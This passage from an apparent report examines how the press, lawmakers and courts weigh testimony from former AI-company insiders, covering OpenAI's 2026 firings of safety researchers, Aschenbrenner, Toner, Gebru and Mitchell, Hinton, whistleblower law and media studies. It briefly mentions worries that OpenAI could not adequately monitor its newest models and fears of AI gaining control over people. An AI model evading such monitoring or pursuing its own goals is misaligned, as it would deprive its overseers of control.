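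The number of people who replied in public doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at frontier companies share Coxon's views, but isn't sure they are a majority.

### Asking the staff

Open letters are a poor way to find out how many employees share a view. Nobody knows how many employees read the July 2026 letter and declined to sign, and people decline for many reasons.

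A letter from OpenAI's staff in November 2023 came much closer to a full count. After the board removed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, threatening to leave unless he returned. But they had reasons to sign besides support for Altman. The company had been about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of some $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Colleagues could also see who had signed. Ilya Sutskever signed too, days after voting to remove Altman and weeks after writing his memo against Altman. His signature shows that he wanted the crisis to end, not that he was satisfied with Altman's leadership.

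For a report published in March 2024, Gladstone AI, a firm that advised the US State Department, privately asked technical staff at AI companies to estimate the chance of an AI incident that year leading to "global and irreversible effects". Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report described the estimates as informal and probably biased. Without the number of people asked, the range also can't show what a typical employee thought.

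Companies do survey their staff on some questions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could fully replace a junior AI researcher, and all 18 said no. Most of them were heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, which made them a sensible group to ask about the model's abilities, but they would be a bad sample for a survey on whether managers take safety seriously.

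A useful survey on that question would need an outside organisation to draw names at random, promise anonymity and publish how many people refused to answer. It should ask about general worries and about specific events, such as whether the person had seen the company skip a promised test in the past year. It should also ask how worried each person was when they joined, because a company where 30% of the staff are alarmed and nearly all of them arrived that way is in a very different position from one where the same share became alarmed at work.

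### Leavers who defend their companies

Lawmakers have shown little interest in former employees who speak well of a company's safety work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over responsibility for alignment research after Leike left for Anthropic in May 2024, and moved to Anthropic himself that August. Schulman wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for that research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

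Leike and Schulman had led much the same work at OpenAI, left within three months of each other, joined the same competitor and gave opposite accounts of the support they had received. Both may have been right, since Leike was describing the months before he resigned and OpenAI may have increased its support after he embarrassed it. As a co-founder, Schulman may also have found it easier to get what he asked for, or may have been more reluctant to hurt the company. Senators could have asked both men how much computing power the team had each month, but at the Senate hearing that September they heard only Leike's side.

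Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025, gave a more detailed defence in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*. He wrote that safety was a bigger concern there than outsiders might guess, that many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm, and that the company published too little of their work. He worked on a coding product, so his view of this was limited, and a safety researcher who feared losing control of AI might have found his description alarming. But he had not joined out of fear of AI, so his account is a useful addition to those of people who had.

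### Former members of religious movements

Sociologists of religion have debated a similar problem since the 1970s, when former members of the Unification Church and other new religious movements began telling newspapers and courts about their experiences. David Bromley, Anson Shupe and Joseph Ventimiglia (1979) called many of these stories "atrocity tales". They argued that the stories served to justify action against the movements, whether or not each one was true.

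The Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson argued that scholars and courts cannot readily treat apostates, people who have turned against a former faith, as reliable witnesses. In his view, apostates have a reason to explain away their years of devotion, and the easiest explanation is that the movement deceived them. He made this argument in *Apostates and New Religious Movements* (1994), an essay that the Church of Scientology has published.

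Research on people who had left more quietly gave this view some support. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial movements. In *Leaving Cults* (1987), he reported that 67% felt wiser for the experience and only 9% felt duped or brainwashed. Newspaper readers of the time were unlikely to hear from the people who felt wiser, because they had little reason to call reporters. James Lewis (1986) found that former members who had been through deprogramming spoke far more harshly of their old groups than people who had left without it. In deprogramming, opponents of a movement argued members out of it, sometimes by force. The opponents may have taught them to see their past that way. But families were also more likely to intervene in the worst cases, so the difference doesn't show that the harsher accounts were wrong.

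Wilson's critics replied that current members have biases too. Benjamin Zablocki (1996) compared accounts of religious communities from people who had stayed and people who had left, and found the two groups about equally reliable. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi accused scholars of being too friendly to the movements they studied. He pointed out that in the cases that ended in disaster, hostile outsiders and former members had been closer to the truth.

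Deborah Layton escaped from Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, in May 1978. The next month she swore in an affidavit that its leader, Jim Jones, was rehearsing mass suicide. More than 900 people died there that November. A rule that apostates are unreliable would have given officials a reason to ignore her.

But Beit-Hallahmi's argument has its own selection problem, because it looks only at movements that ended in disaster, where the people who predicted disaster are bound to look good. Judging former members in general would also require counting the warnings about movements where nothing terrible happened. Accounts by supposed insiders can also be false. In 1836 Maria Monk published a bestseller about murder and abuse in a Montreal convent where she claimed to have been a nun. William Stone, a Protestant newspaper editor, went through the building with her book and found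 that her description didn't match it.

In *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), Bromley drew a more useful distinction than Wilson's. Defectors negotiate a quiet exit, whistleblowers testify to an outside authority about particular disputed practices, and apostates join a coalition opposed to the organisation. By these definitions, most people who leave AI companies are defectors. The anonymous employees who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts were whistleblowers. Coxon looks more like an apostate, a term Bromley used to describe a role, not as an insult. According to Goertzel, Coxon told *Time* that he hopes to do work similar to that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. If Pirate Wires is right, he also shared a publicist with the industry's opponents.

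An AI company is not a sect, and the comparison can easily become a slur. AI staff join for pay and interesting problems as well as belief, and can usually find another job within weeks. Coxon's former chief executive agreed with much of what Coxon said, whereas Jim Jones did not agree with Deborah Layton. But Wright's method would work just as well for AI companies. A researcher could draw 200 names at random from the online profiles of people who have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind since 2023, and ask each person in confidence what they had seen and why they left.

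## Grievance and motive: when a critic has a stake

Some former employees of AI companies left on bad terms. Companies and their defenders tend to call such people "disgruntled", usually as a reason to stop listening to them. The word combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that the critic is angry, that anger caused the criticism, and that the criticism is false.

Suppose a company passes over a tester for promotion, and a month later she gives a regulator the log of a safety test that her manager cut short. Her anger explains why she acted when colleagues who had seen the same log did not. But the log is genuine, and her feelings about her manager don't change the fact that he cut the test short. If she had no log and said only that he "never cared about safety", her anger might have led her to that judgement as well as given her the courage to voice it.

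Anger can make a former employee speak, and it can also change what she says, but only the second is a reason to doubt her. In *Beyond Simple Pessimism* (1993), the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Phoebe Ellsworth and Kari Edwards put students in an angry or a sad mood and had them interpret ambiguous events. The angry students were more likely to blame people, while the sad students were more likely to blame circumstances. An angry former employee may likewise sincerely mistake confusion for recklessness.

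Sometimes a critic's anger comes from the wrongdoing itself. Someone whose company ignores her warning and then fires her will probably be angry, so listeners can expect anger from many people whose claims are true.

### When motive is relevant

In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton argues that attacking a speaker's bias is sometimes reasonable and sometimes fallacious. Such attacks are most reasonable against testimony, because listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. American courts also allow evidence of a witness's bias. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors tell a jury that a defence witness and the defendant belonged to the same secret prison gang, whose members had sworn to lie for one another.

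Suppose a former employee says that her manager cancelled a test. If she bears no grudge, she might be ten times as likely to say this if it happened as if it didn't, and a listener who initially thought it 50% likely that the test was cancelled should move to 91%. If she hates her manager, she might be only twice as likely, and the same listener should move to 67%. But if she produces the manager's email cancelling the test, and the company's mail server has the same email, her grudge makes almost no difference because the listener hardly needs her word.

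A grievance matters a little even when the critic supplies documents, because an angry person may hand over the worst email and keep the one that explains it. Anyone assessing the email should ask the company for the rest of the correspondence. "She's bitter about her promotion" is a fair reply to the claim that "management never cared," but it is a fallacy as a reply to a genuine email. The company's account deserves the same scrutiny, since an employer that has just fired someone also has a stake in how the public judges the firing.

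### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits her with coining "pacing", the term for slowing AI development that more than a thousand AI employees used in their July letter.

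OpenAI accused the three of mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not describe the information. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that the company seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", although nobody outside yet knew what the researchers had shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who withheld judgement and explained that California law generally protects reports to the government or inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

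On 8 October the three published a four-page letter addressed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They denied telling *The Information* about worries, the subject of a 1 September article, that people could not adequately monitor OpenAI's latest Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, to honour its promise to bring in outside assessors, and to let its safety staff talk freely with outside researchers. They feared that the company would use the firings as a reason to end or restrict METR's work.

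Each of them also described the dismissal on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

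According to CBS News, OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, and called them a breach of trust. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also supplied an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

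Later that month, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) linked the firings to conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert.

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they named the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time of the chats. Redwood, a nonprofit, had investigated the Hugging Face break-in alongside METR. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

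The lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Constantin does not identify the two employees, though a reader could easily assume that they were among the three whom OpenAI later fired.

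The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. If that is true, they are better described as employees who lost their jobs over a disputed accusation.

### What each account predicts

OpenAI and the researchers have both made claims that an investigator could test.

| Question | If OpenAI is right | If the researchers are right | What would help settle it |
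| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did they share? | Secrets, without permission | Only material that was authorised or contained no secrets | OpenAI's investigation file; copies kept by METR or Greenblatt |
| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | She opened messages after her recruiting work ended | She did not, and she had asked IT to remove her access | Access logs and her request to IT |
| Which rule did they break? | A clear policy older than the conduct | A vague policy, or none | The dated policy |
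| Does OpenAI treat others alike? | Staff with no safety complaints lost their jobs for similar breaches | Such staff kept their jobs | Disciplinary records with names removed |
| What happens to METR? | OpenAI keeps working with it | OpenAI may cut its access | Later agreements and reports |

Only the last question is easy for the public to follow. In mid-November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside organisations that would embed assessors in the company. This counts against the fear that the firings were meant to get rid of METR, though OpenAI made the decision after several weeks of bad publicity. The decision gives little evidence about whether the researchers broke a rule.

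The two sides disagree on fewer points than their public statements suggest. Wang accepts that she had access to the inbox, but in the explanation Forlini and NPR report, she doesn't say whether she used it after her recruiting work ended. Balesni accepts that he shared some material. According to the Associated Press, the researchers wrote that he took care "to remove sensitive details" first. He and OpenAI may simply disagree about which details were sensitive.

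OpenAI said the problem went *beyond* work with an evaluator, which also suggests that this work was part of the problem. That fits what Korbak says he heard. His account of the meeting describes something he observed, and OpenAI's head of safety could confirm or deny it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, but that is a claim about what executives were thinking, which he has no direct way to know, and he has a good deal at stake in it.

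The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone sending stolen designs would want the messages to vanish, but so would many security-minded people who were only gossiping about work. The auto-delete setting may also have deleted the best evidence in the researchers' favour. Greenblatt can say what he received, though he would not be a neutral witness.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its findings, such as the privacy of former staff and the secrecy of the material. The three could remove the privacy objection by publicly consenting to the findings' release with technical secrets blacked out. Balesni has already invited OpenAI to write to them with specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. Consenting to publication would be more convincing than that invitation, because a person who had leaked designs would have good reason to refuse.

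OpenAI could also have found real breaches and been readier to act on them because the three researchers were inconvenient. If it would have fired an accountant with no views on safety for the same breaches, the researchers' safety work doesn't explain the firings, even if some executives were glad to see them go.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher and investor

OpenAI and a safety researcher had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what either had leaked. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI, after removing anything sensitive. According to him, when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed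 to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him that his memo to the board about security was a reason it fired him instead of warning him.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, added that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, but warned readers that they had only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. OpenAI had not responded after more than a week, and later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

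The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology, and that the company had not told the public. Aschenbrenner wrote his memo after that breach. The report therefore supports his claim that OpenAI had a security problem, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired him.

In the podcast interview he also announced an investment firm, Situational Awareness, which bets on companies that should gain if AI advances as fast as he predicts. It managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Besides any wish to make OpenAI look bad out of resentment, he therefore has a financial incentive to make rapid AI progress look inevitable. That is a reason to discount his forecasts somewhat, though he also stands to lose a lot of money if they are wrong. American investment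 managers of that size must disclose many of their holdings each quarter, so anyone can check whether his investments match what he says. Neither motive applies to the security memo, which he wrote before he lost his job or had a fund.

### Helen Toner's stake

Toner's stake is her reputation. OpenAI's independent directors held no shares in the company, so she had no equity to protect. She voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he came back, so any later evidence that he misled people makes her vote look wiser. She had also lost a dispute about the company's direction. According to Fortune, three directors focused on AGI safety left the board around the time of Altman's return.

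Helen Toner lost her board seat days after she voted to remove Altman, so that loss can't explain her vote. A quarrel from October 2023 is a more plausible motive. She and two colleagues had published a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman objected. Toner said in May 2024 that he had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, though she added that the directors had already been seriously discussing whether to fire him. If any of them kept dated notes of those discussions, these would show whether her distrust came before the quarrel.

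Lawmakers should treat Toner as an interested party, much as they would Altman or a director who joined the board after his return. Her stake is a reason to seek corroboration for her opinion of Altman's honesty, but documents and other witnesses determine whether her factual claims held up. Her restraint at the Senate hearing counts in her favour.

### How the law treats a whistleblower's motive

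Most legislators now disregard spite when deciding whether an informant deserves protection. In 1863 Senator Jacob Howard defended the False Claims Act, which rewards private citizens who expose fraud against the US government, as "setting a rogue to catch a rogue".

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 originally required whistleblowers, in most cases, to act in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), a tribunal accepted that Mrs Street reasonably believed her allegations against her manager, but found that she had made them out of personal antagonism. The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's decision that the Act therefore did not protect her. This meant that an employer could defeat a whistleblower's claim by proving that she had acted out of dislike, even if she had good grounds for her allegations.

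Under Britain's Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, bad faith no longer removes a whistleblower's protection for disclosures made since 25 June of that year, though a tribunal may cut compensation by up to 25%. The whistleblower must instead reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), an estate agency manager had complained that misstated accounts were reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including him. The Court of Appeal upheld his claim and said that the public interest need not be a whistleblower's main motive.

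The British compromise is sensible, because a person's malice may affect how much money they deserve but not whether anyone should investigate their report. Motive is also irrelevant to protection under the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, and in 2012 Congress provided that federal employees' disclosures can't be excluded from protection because of motive. The test in California's SB 53 is whether an employee had "reasonable cause to believe" there was a danger or a violation.

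The European Court of Human Rights gives motive more weight. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), it ruled for an official who had leaked two letters to a newspaper, but said that a personal grievance or hope of gain would have weakened his claim. When someone leaks to the press, the public may read the accusation before anyone has investigated it.

Courts look harder at the employer's reasons. Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Korbak, Wang or Balesni could use this rule only if they had reported something inside OpenAI or to the authorities, since the statute doesn't cover what they told METR. Federal whistleblower law on financial fraud is similar. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that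 a whistleblower need not prove that his employer meant to retaliate, only that his report contributed to its decision to fire him.

### Evidence on retaliation and reward

Whistleblowers who say their employers punished them are often right, but estimates of how common retaliation is vary widely. In a 1999 study by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, 69% of American whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or had to retire. In a survey of more than 7,600 Australian public servants, which A. J. Brown published in 2008, only about 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The studies covered different countries and employers, and they also found their subjects differently. People with dramatic stories are easier to find and more willing to talk to researchers, while the Australian team surveyed whole workforces and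 so reached many people whose reports had caused little trouble.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales worked out who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with assets above $750 million. To exclude weak accusations, they left out lawsuits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for very little. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

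In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of exposing the fraud. The figure comes from fewer than 40 cases and relies on the employees' own accounts of why their employers acted. Still, the frauds were serious enough to pass the study's screening, and anyone who ignored disgruntled employees would have dismissed most of the named employees who exposed them, since most had a grievance by the end.

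Dyck and his colleagues also tested whether money corrupts whistleblowers. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government share in what it recovers, and health care companies are especially open to such claims because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries, though health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no evidence that the larger rewards had produced more frivolous suits. A claimant collects only if the government recovers money, so an employee who invents a fraud will usually get nothing.

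## Why ethics insiders and safety insiders are believed differently

The best-known AI ethics insiders are Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked at Google. Ethics insiders are concerned mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. AI safety insiders, such as William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, worry mainly about loss of control, catastrophic misuse or extinction. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over sensitive information five years after Google made a similar accusation against Mitchell, which came eleven weeks after Gebru left. Critics have argued that the press and lawmakers listen more readily to safety insiders than to ethics insiders, but the evidence for that is mixed.

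### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team of about a dozen people. In autumn 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper was about large language models, the systems that chatbots now run on, and reported no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks raised in a draft of the paper. Training the models uses a lot of energy. The training text is too large for anyone to check for racist or sexist language. Work on ever larger models draws effort away from systems that might understand language. The models' fluent output easily fools people.

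Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that late that November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and her team's from it. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send. By Gebru's account, one objection was that the paper was too bleak about the technology. Gebru replied with six pages of comments, then offered to take her name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was settled.

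The same day, she emailed a list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because doing so made no difference. Kacholia rejected the terms the next day and ended her employment immediately, citing that email.

Gebru had offered to leave only on a condition and at a later date. Google calls her exit a resignation, but the company chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason, so her own word, "firing", seems more accurate.

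Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces messages to staff from Gebru and from Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Both accounts could be true, since she could have done all this without submitting the paper for review on time.

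Dean also complained that the paper had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. That is a weak reason to suppress a paper with 128 references, because authors can quickly add missing citations. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. An academic conference later accepted the paper.

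Some colleagues had less sympathy for Gebru. One told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and that people avoided certain technical topics for fear of an argument about race or gender. Google explained its secrecy by saying that managers expected her to circulate their feedback. But even some people who disapproved of her conduct thought Google had handled the matter badly.

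Mitchell believed that racism and sexism contributed to Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources, she wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents of alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes a company statement accusing her of taking confidential business documents and "private data of other employees". Her lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two accounts can overlap, because notes about discrimination at work would almost certainly contain private information about colleagues. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quotes her writing that her team was being "increasingly punished" for its distress over Gebru.

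### How the press and Congress responded

Gebru won support quickly. Two days after she announced her exit, Fortune (2020) reported more than 1,400 signatures on a letter of solidarity, nearly 600 of them from Google staff. MIT Technology Review soon reported 1,400 signatures from inside Google and 1,900 from outside.

Within about two weeks, nine members of Congress, including Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Google's chief executive to ask whether he planned to review the dismissal and what the company's rules were for publishing research (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2020). In June 2021 five Democratic senators, including Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2024 hearing of insiders, sent Google a letter asking for an audit of its record on racial equity (The Hill, *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*). Clarke and nine other House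 members made the same request (Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke).

In March 2021, three years before the "right to warn" letter, a group of Google employees wrote to state and national lawmakers asking for stronger whistleblower protection for AI researchers, VentureBeat reported.

Google made some concessions over how it treated its researchers, but it also tightened its control over what they published. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and Google said it would start grading executives on workforce diversity. It also told researchers that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

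### Hinton's departure

Geoffrey Hinton had a much easier exit. He was 75, a vice president at Google and one of the scientists whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible. The *New York Times* broke the news of his departure on 1 May 2023. The next day he told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" about machines getting control over people, as Korn reported.

Hinton was not a whistleblower in the strict sense. His warning was a forecast, he disclosed nothing about Google's conduct, and he wrote on Twitter that the company had acted very responsibly. An opinion article in West Hawaii Today (2023) made the same objection, arguing that a real whistleblower would tell the public what was happening inside Google.

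Hinton also gave up little by leaving. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he gave his age as part of the reason from the start. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he dismisses the popular story of his exit as "a myth" and says he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, though leaving did let him talk about the risks more freely.

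The senators' remarks in 2024 implied that insiders should be ranked by how much access they had and how much they had lost. By that standard, Gebru would rank above Hinton, because she described events she had taken part in and lost her job in the middle of her career.

When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru's critique, he said that her and her colleagues' concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. He came close to conceding that Gebru had done the harder thing when he added that speaking out is easier for someone who has already left. He was comparing only how bad each outcome would be, which doesn't settle whether Gebru was right, since a smaller harm can be more likely than a larger one.

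Mitchell was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal, according to Fortune (2023). Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, said in an interview published by Fast Company Middle East that women, particularly Black women and women of colour, had generally raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI. People found them "easy to ignore", she said, but treated a warning as true once they were "hearing it from the father".

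Whittaker is right about the order of events at Google. But Hinton and Gebru differed in rank, subject and date as well as in race and gender, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### What the counts show

Several researchers have measured which AI risks the press and legislators discuss. Their results do not suggest that extinction has crowded out discrimination.

| Measure | Discrimination and related harms | Extinction or loss of control |
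| --- | --- | --- |
| News articles on AI's negative impacts, 2022 to 2024 | 13.0% covered discrimination | 7.2% covered existential risks |
| US state committee reports on AI | Many discussed algorithmic bias | None gave attention to AI pursuing its own goals |
| Former insiders at six Senate hearings, 2023 to 2024 | Mitchell and David Evan Harris | Saunders and Helen Toner |

The first row comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which studied 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries. Economic harms, at about 25%, got more coverage than either subject in the table. Environmental damage, the first risk that MIT Technology Review listed from Gebru's paper, got 1.9%.

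The AI model GPT-4o sorted the harms into categories, and in a test sample it put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong one. The researchers failed to retrieve most of the articles they had found, partly because of paywalls, so they may have missed much of what the large newspapers published about Hinton. An article counts the same whether the reporter endorses a risk or ridicules it.

*Regulating AI* (2026) compares state committee reports with research on how people interact with computers. In that research, 48% of sampled papers covered AI that conflicts with human goals. State legislators evidently found bias and lack of transparency easier to discuss, perhaps because they already had laws on discrimination.

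The witness list comes from Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the six hearings held by Blumenthal's subcommittee. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her table lists 21 people, and she classifies only eight of them solely as industry. Neither Gebru nor Hinton testified. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have all warned of catastrophe, testified at the second hearing. No panel consisted of three ethics researchers.

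The September 2024 hearing allows a more direct comparison because two former insiders from each camp testified together. Judging by Hendrix's transcript, the senators did not favour the safety side. Amy Klobuchar and Alex Padilla both questioned Mitchell, and John Kennedy questioned Harris at length. Blumenthal was the only senator to address a question to Saunders by name. But nobody asked Mitchell how Google had treated her, even though Blumenthal had signed the 2021 letter that cited Gebru's case.

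Ethics insiders and safety insiders may both lose more attention to business news than to each other. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) examines 10,902 headlines published after ChatGPT's release. More than 65% of the most frequent words concerned large technology companies and the people who run them, while jobs, diversity, ethics, copyright and gender together made up about 6%.

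Readers could also form quite different impressions of who gets a hearing, depending on which newspapers they read. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) shows that American coverage of discrimination by AI varies with an outlet's politics, and that left-leaning outlets report on harms to people of colour, such as the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%.

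### Size of the harm and rank of the speaker

Hinton's explanation is that the safety camp's concerns are more serious. Seriousness is a reason to pay attention to a claim, which is different from believing it. Suppose a senator is 95% sure that a hiring program treats 100,000 applicants unfairly, and thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. She believes the ethics insider far more than the safety insider. But a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, so she might reasonably hold her first hearing on extinction.

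Existential risk got about half as much news coverage as discrimination, so the size of a risk does not alone determine how much attention it gets. Very large claims also put many people off. In her 2024 testimony, Toner said that people outside the companies often treat talk of human-level AI as "either science fiction or marketing".

Seniority explains Hinton's reception better. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an American policymaker who mentioned Hinton's fears and said the country must not ignore them.

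But seniority is a poor guide here. Hinton's standing came from his work on how neural networks learn, not from predicting whether they would take over. Gebru had co-written a well-known 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time, so she had a track record in the subject she was warning about.

Seniority doesn't explain the later cases either. Jacob Coxon was 27 and had no reported management role, yet his resignation reached far more people than Hinton's colleagues at Google did. Saunders's title was just "member of technical staff", and Mitchell had a longer career and better-known research than he did.

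### Gender and race

Whittaker's complaint describes what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers it when a listener's prejudice leads him to give her word less credibility than he otherwise would. One of Fricker's examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury can't bring itself to believe a Black defendant over his white accuser. An honest mistake about someone's reliability doesn't count. Fricker also describes a form in which people don't ask someone for her view because they have already discounted it.

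Whittaker's remark about "the father" describes the opposite error, giving a man too much credibility because he looks the part. Fricker mostly doesn't treat excess credibility as testimonial injustice. The philosopher José Medina disagrees. He argues that credibility is comparative, so believing one person too readily can mean believing another too little.

Some of what Gebru and Mitchell reported would fit Fricker's account. In summer 2020, a male colleague praised a new text-generating system on a mailing list. Gebru replied with a prominent woman's warning that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language, and the next people to reply ignored her. Mitchell proposed a way to measure the problem, comparing how likely she was to be left out of a meeting she should attend with how likely a male colleague was to be invited. A consistent gap would be good evidence of unequal treatment,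 though Simonite gives no figures.

Another possible explanation for the mailing list incident is that colleagues avoided Gebru because they found her combative. But Gebru said that, as a Black woman, she felt she had to be outspoken, so her manner may itself have been a response to people ignoring her.

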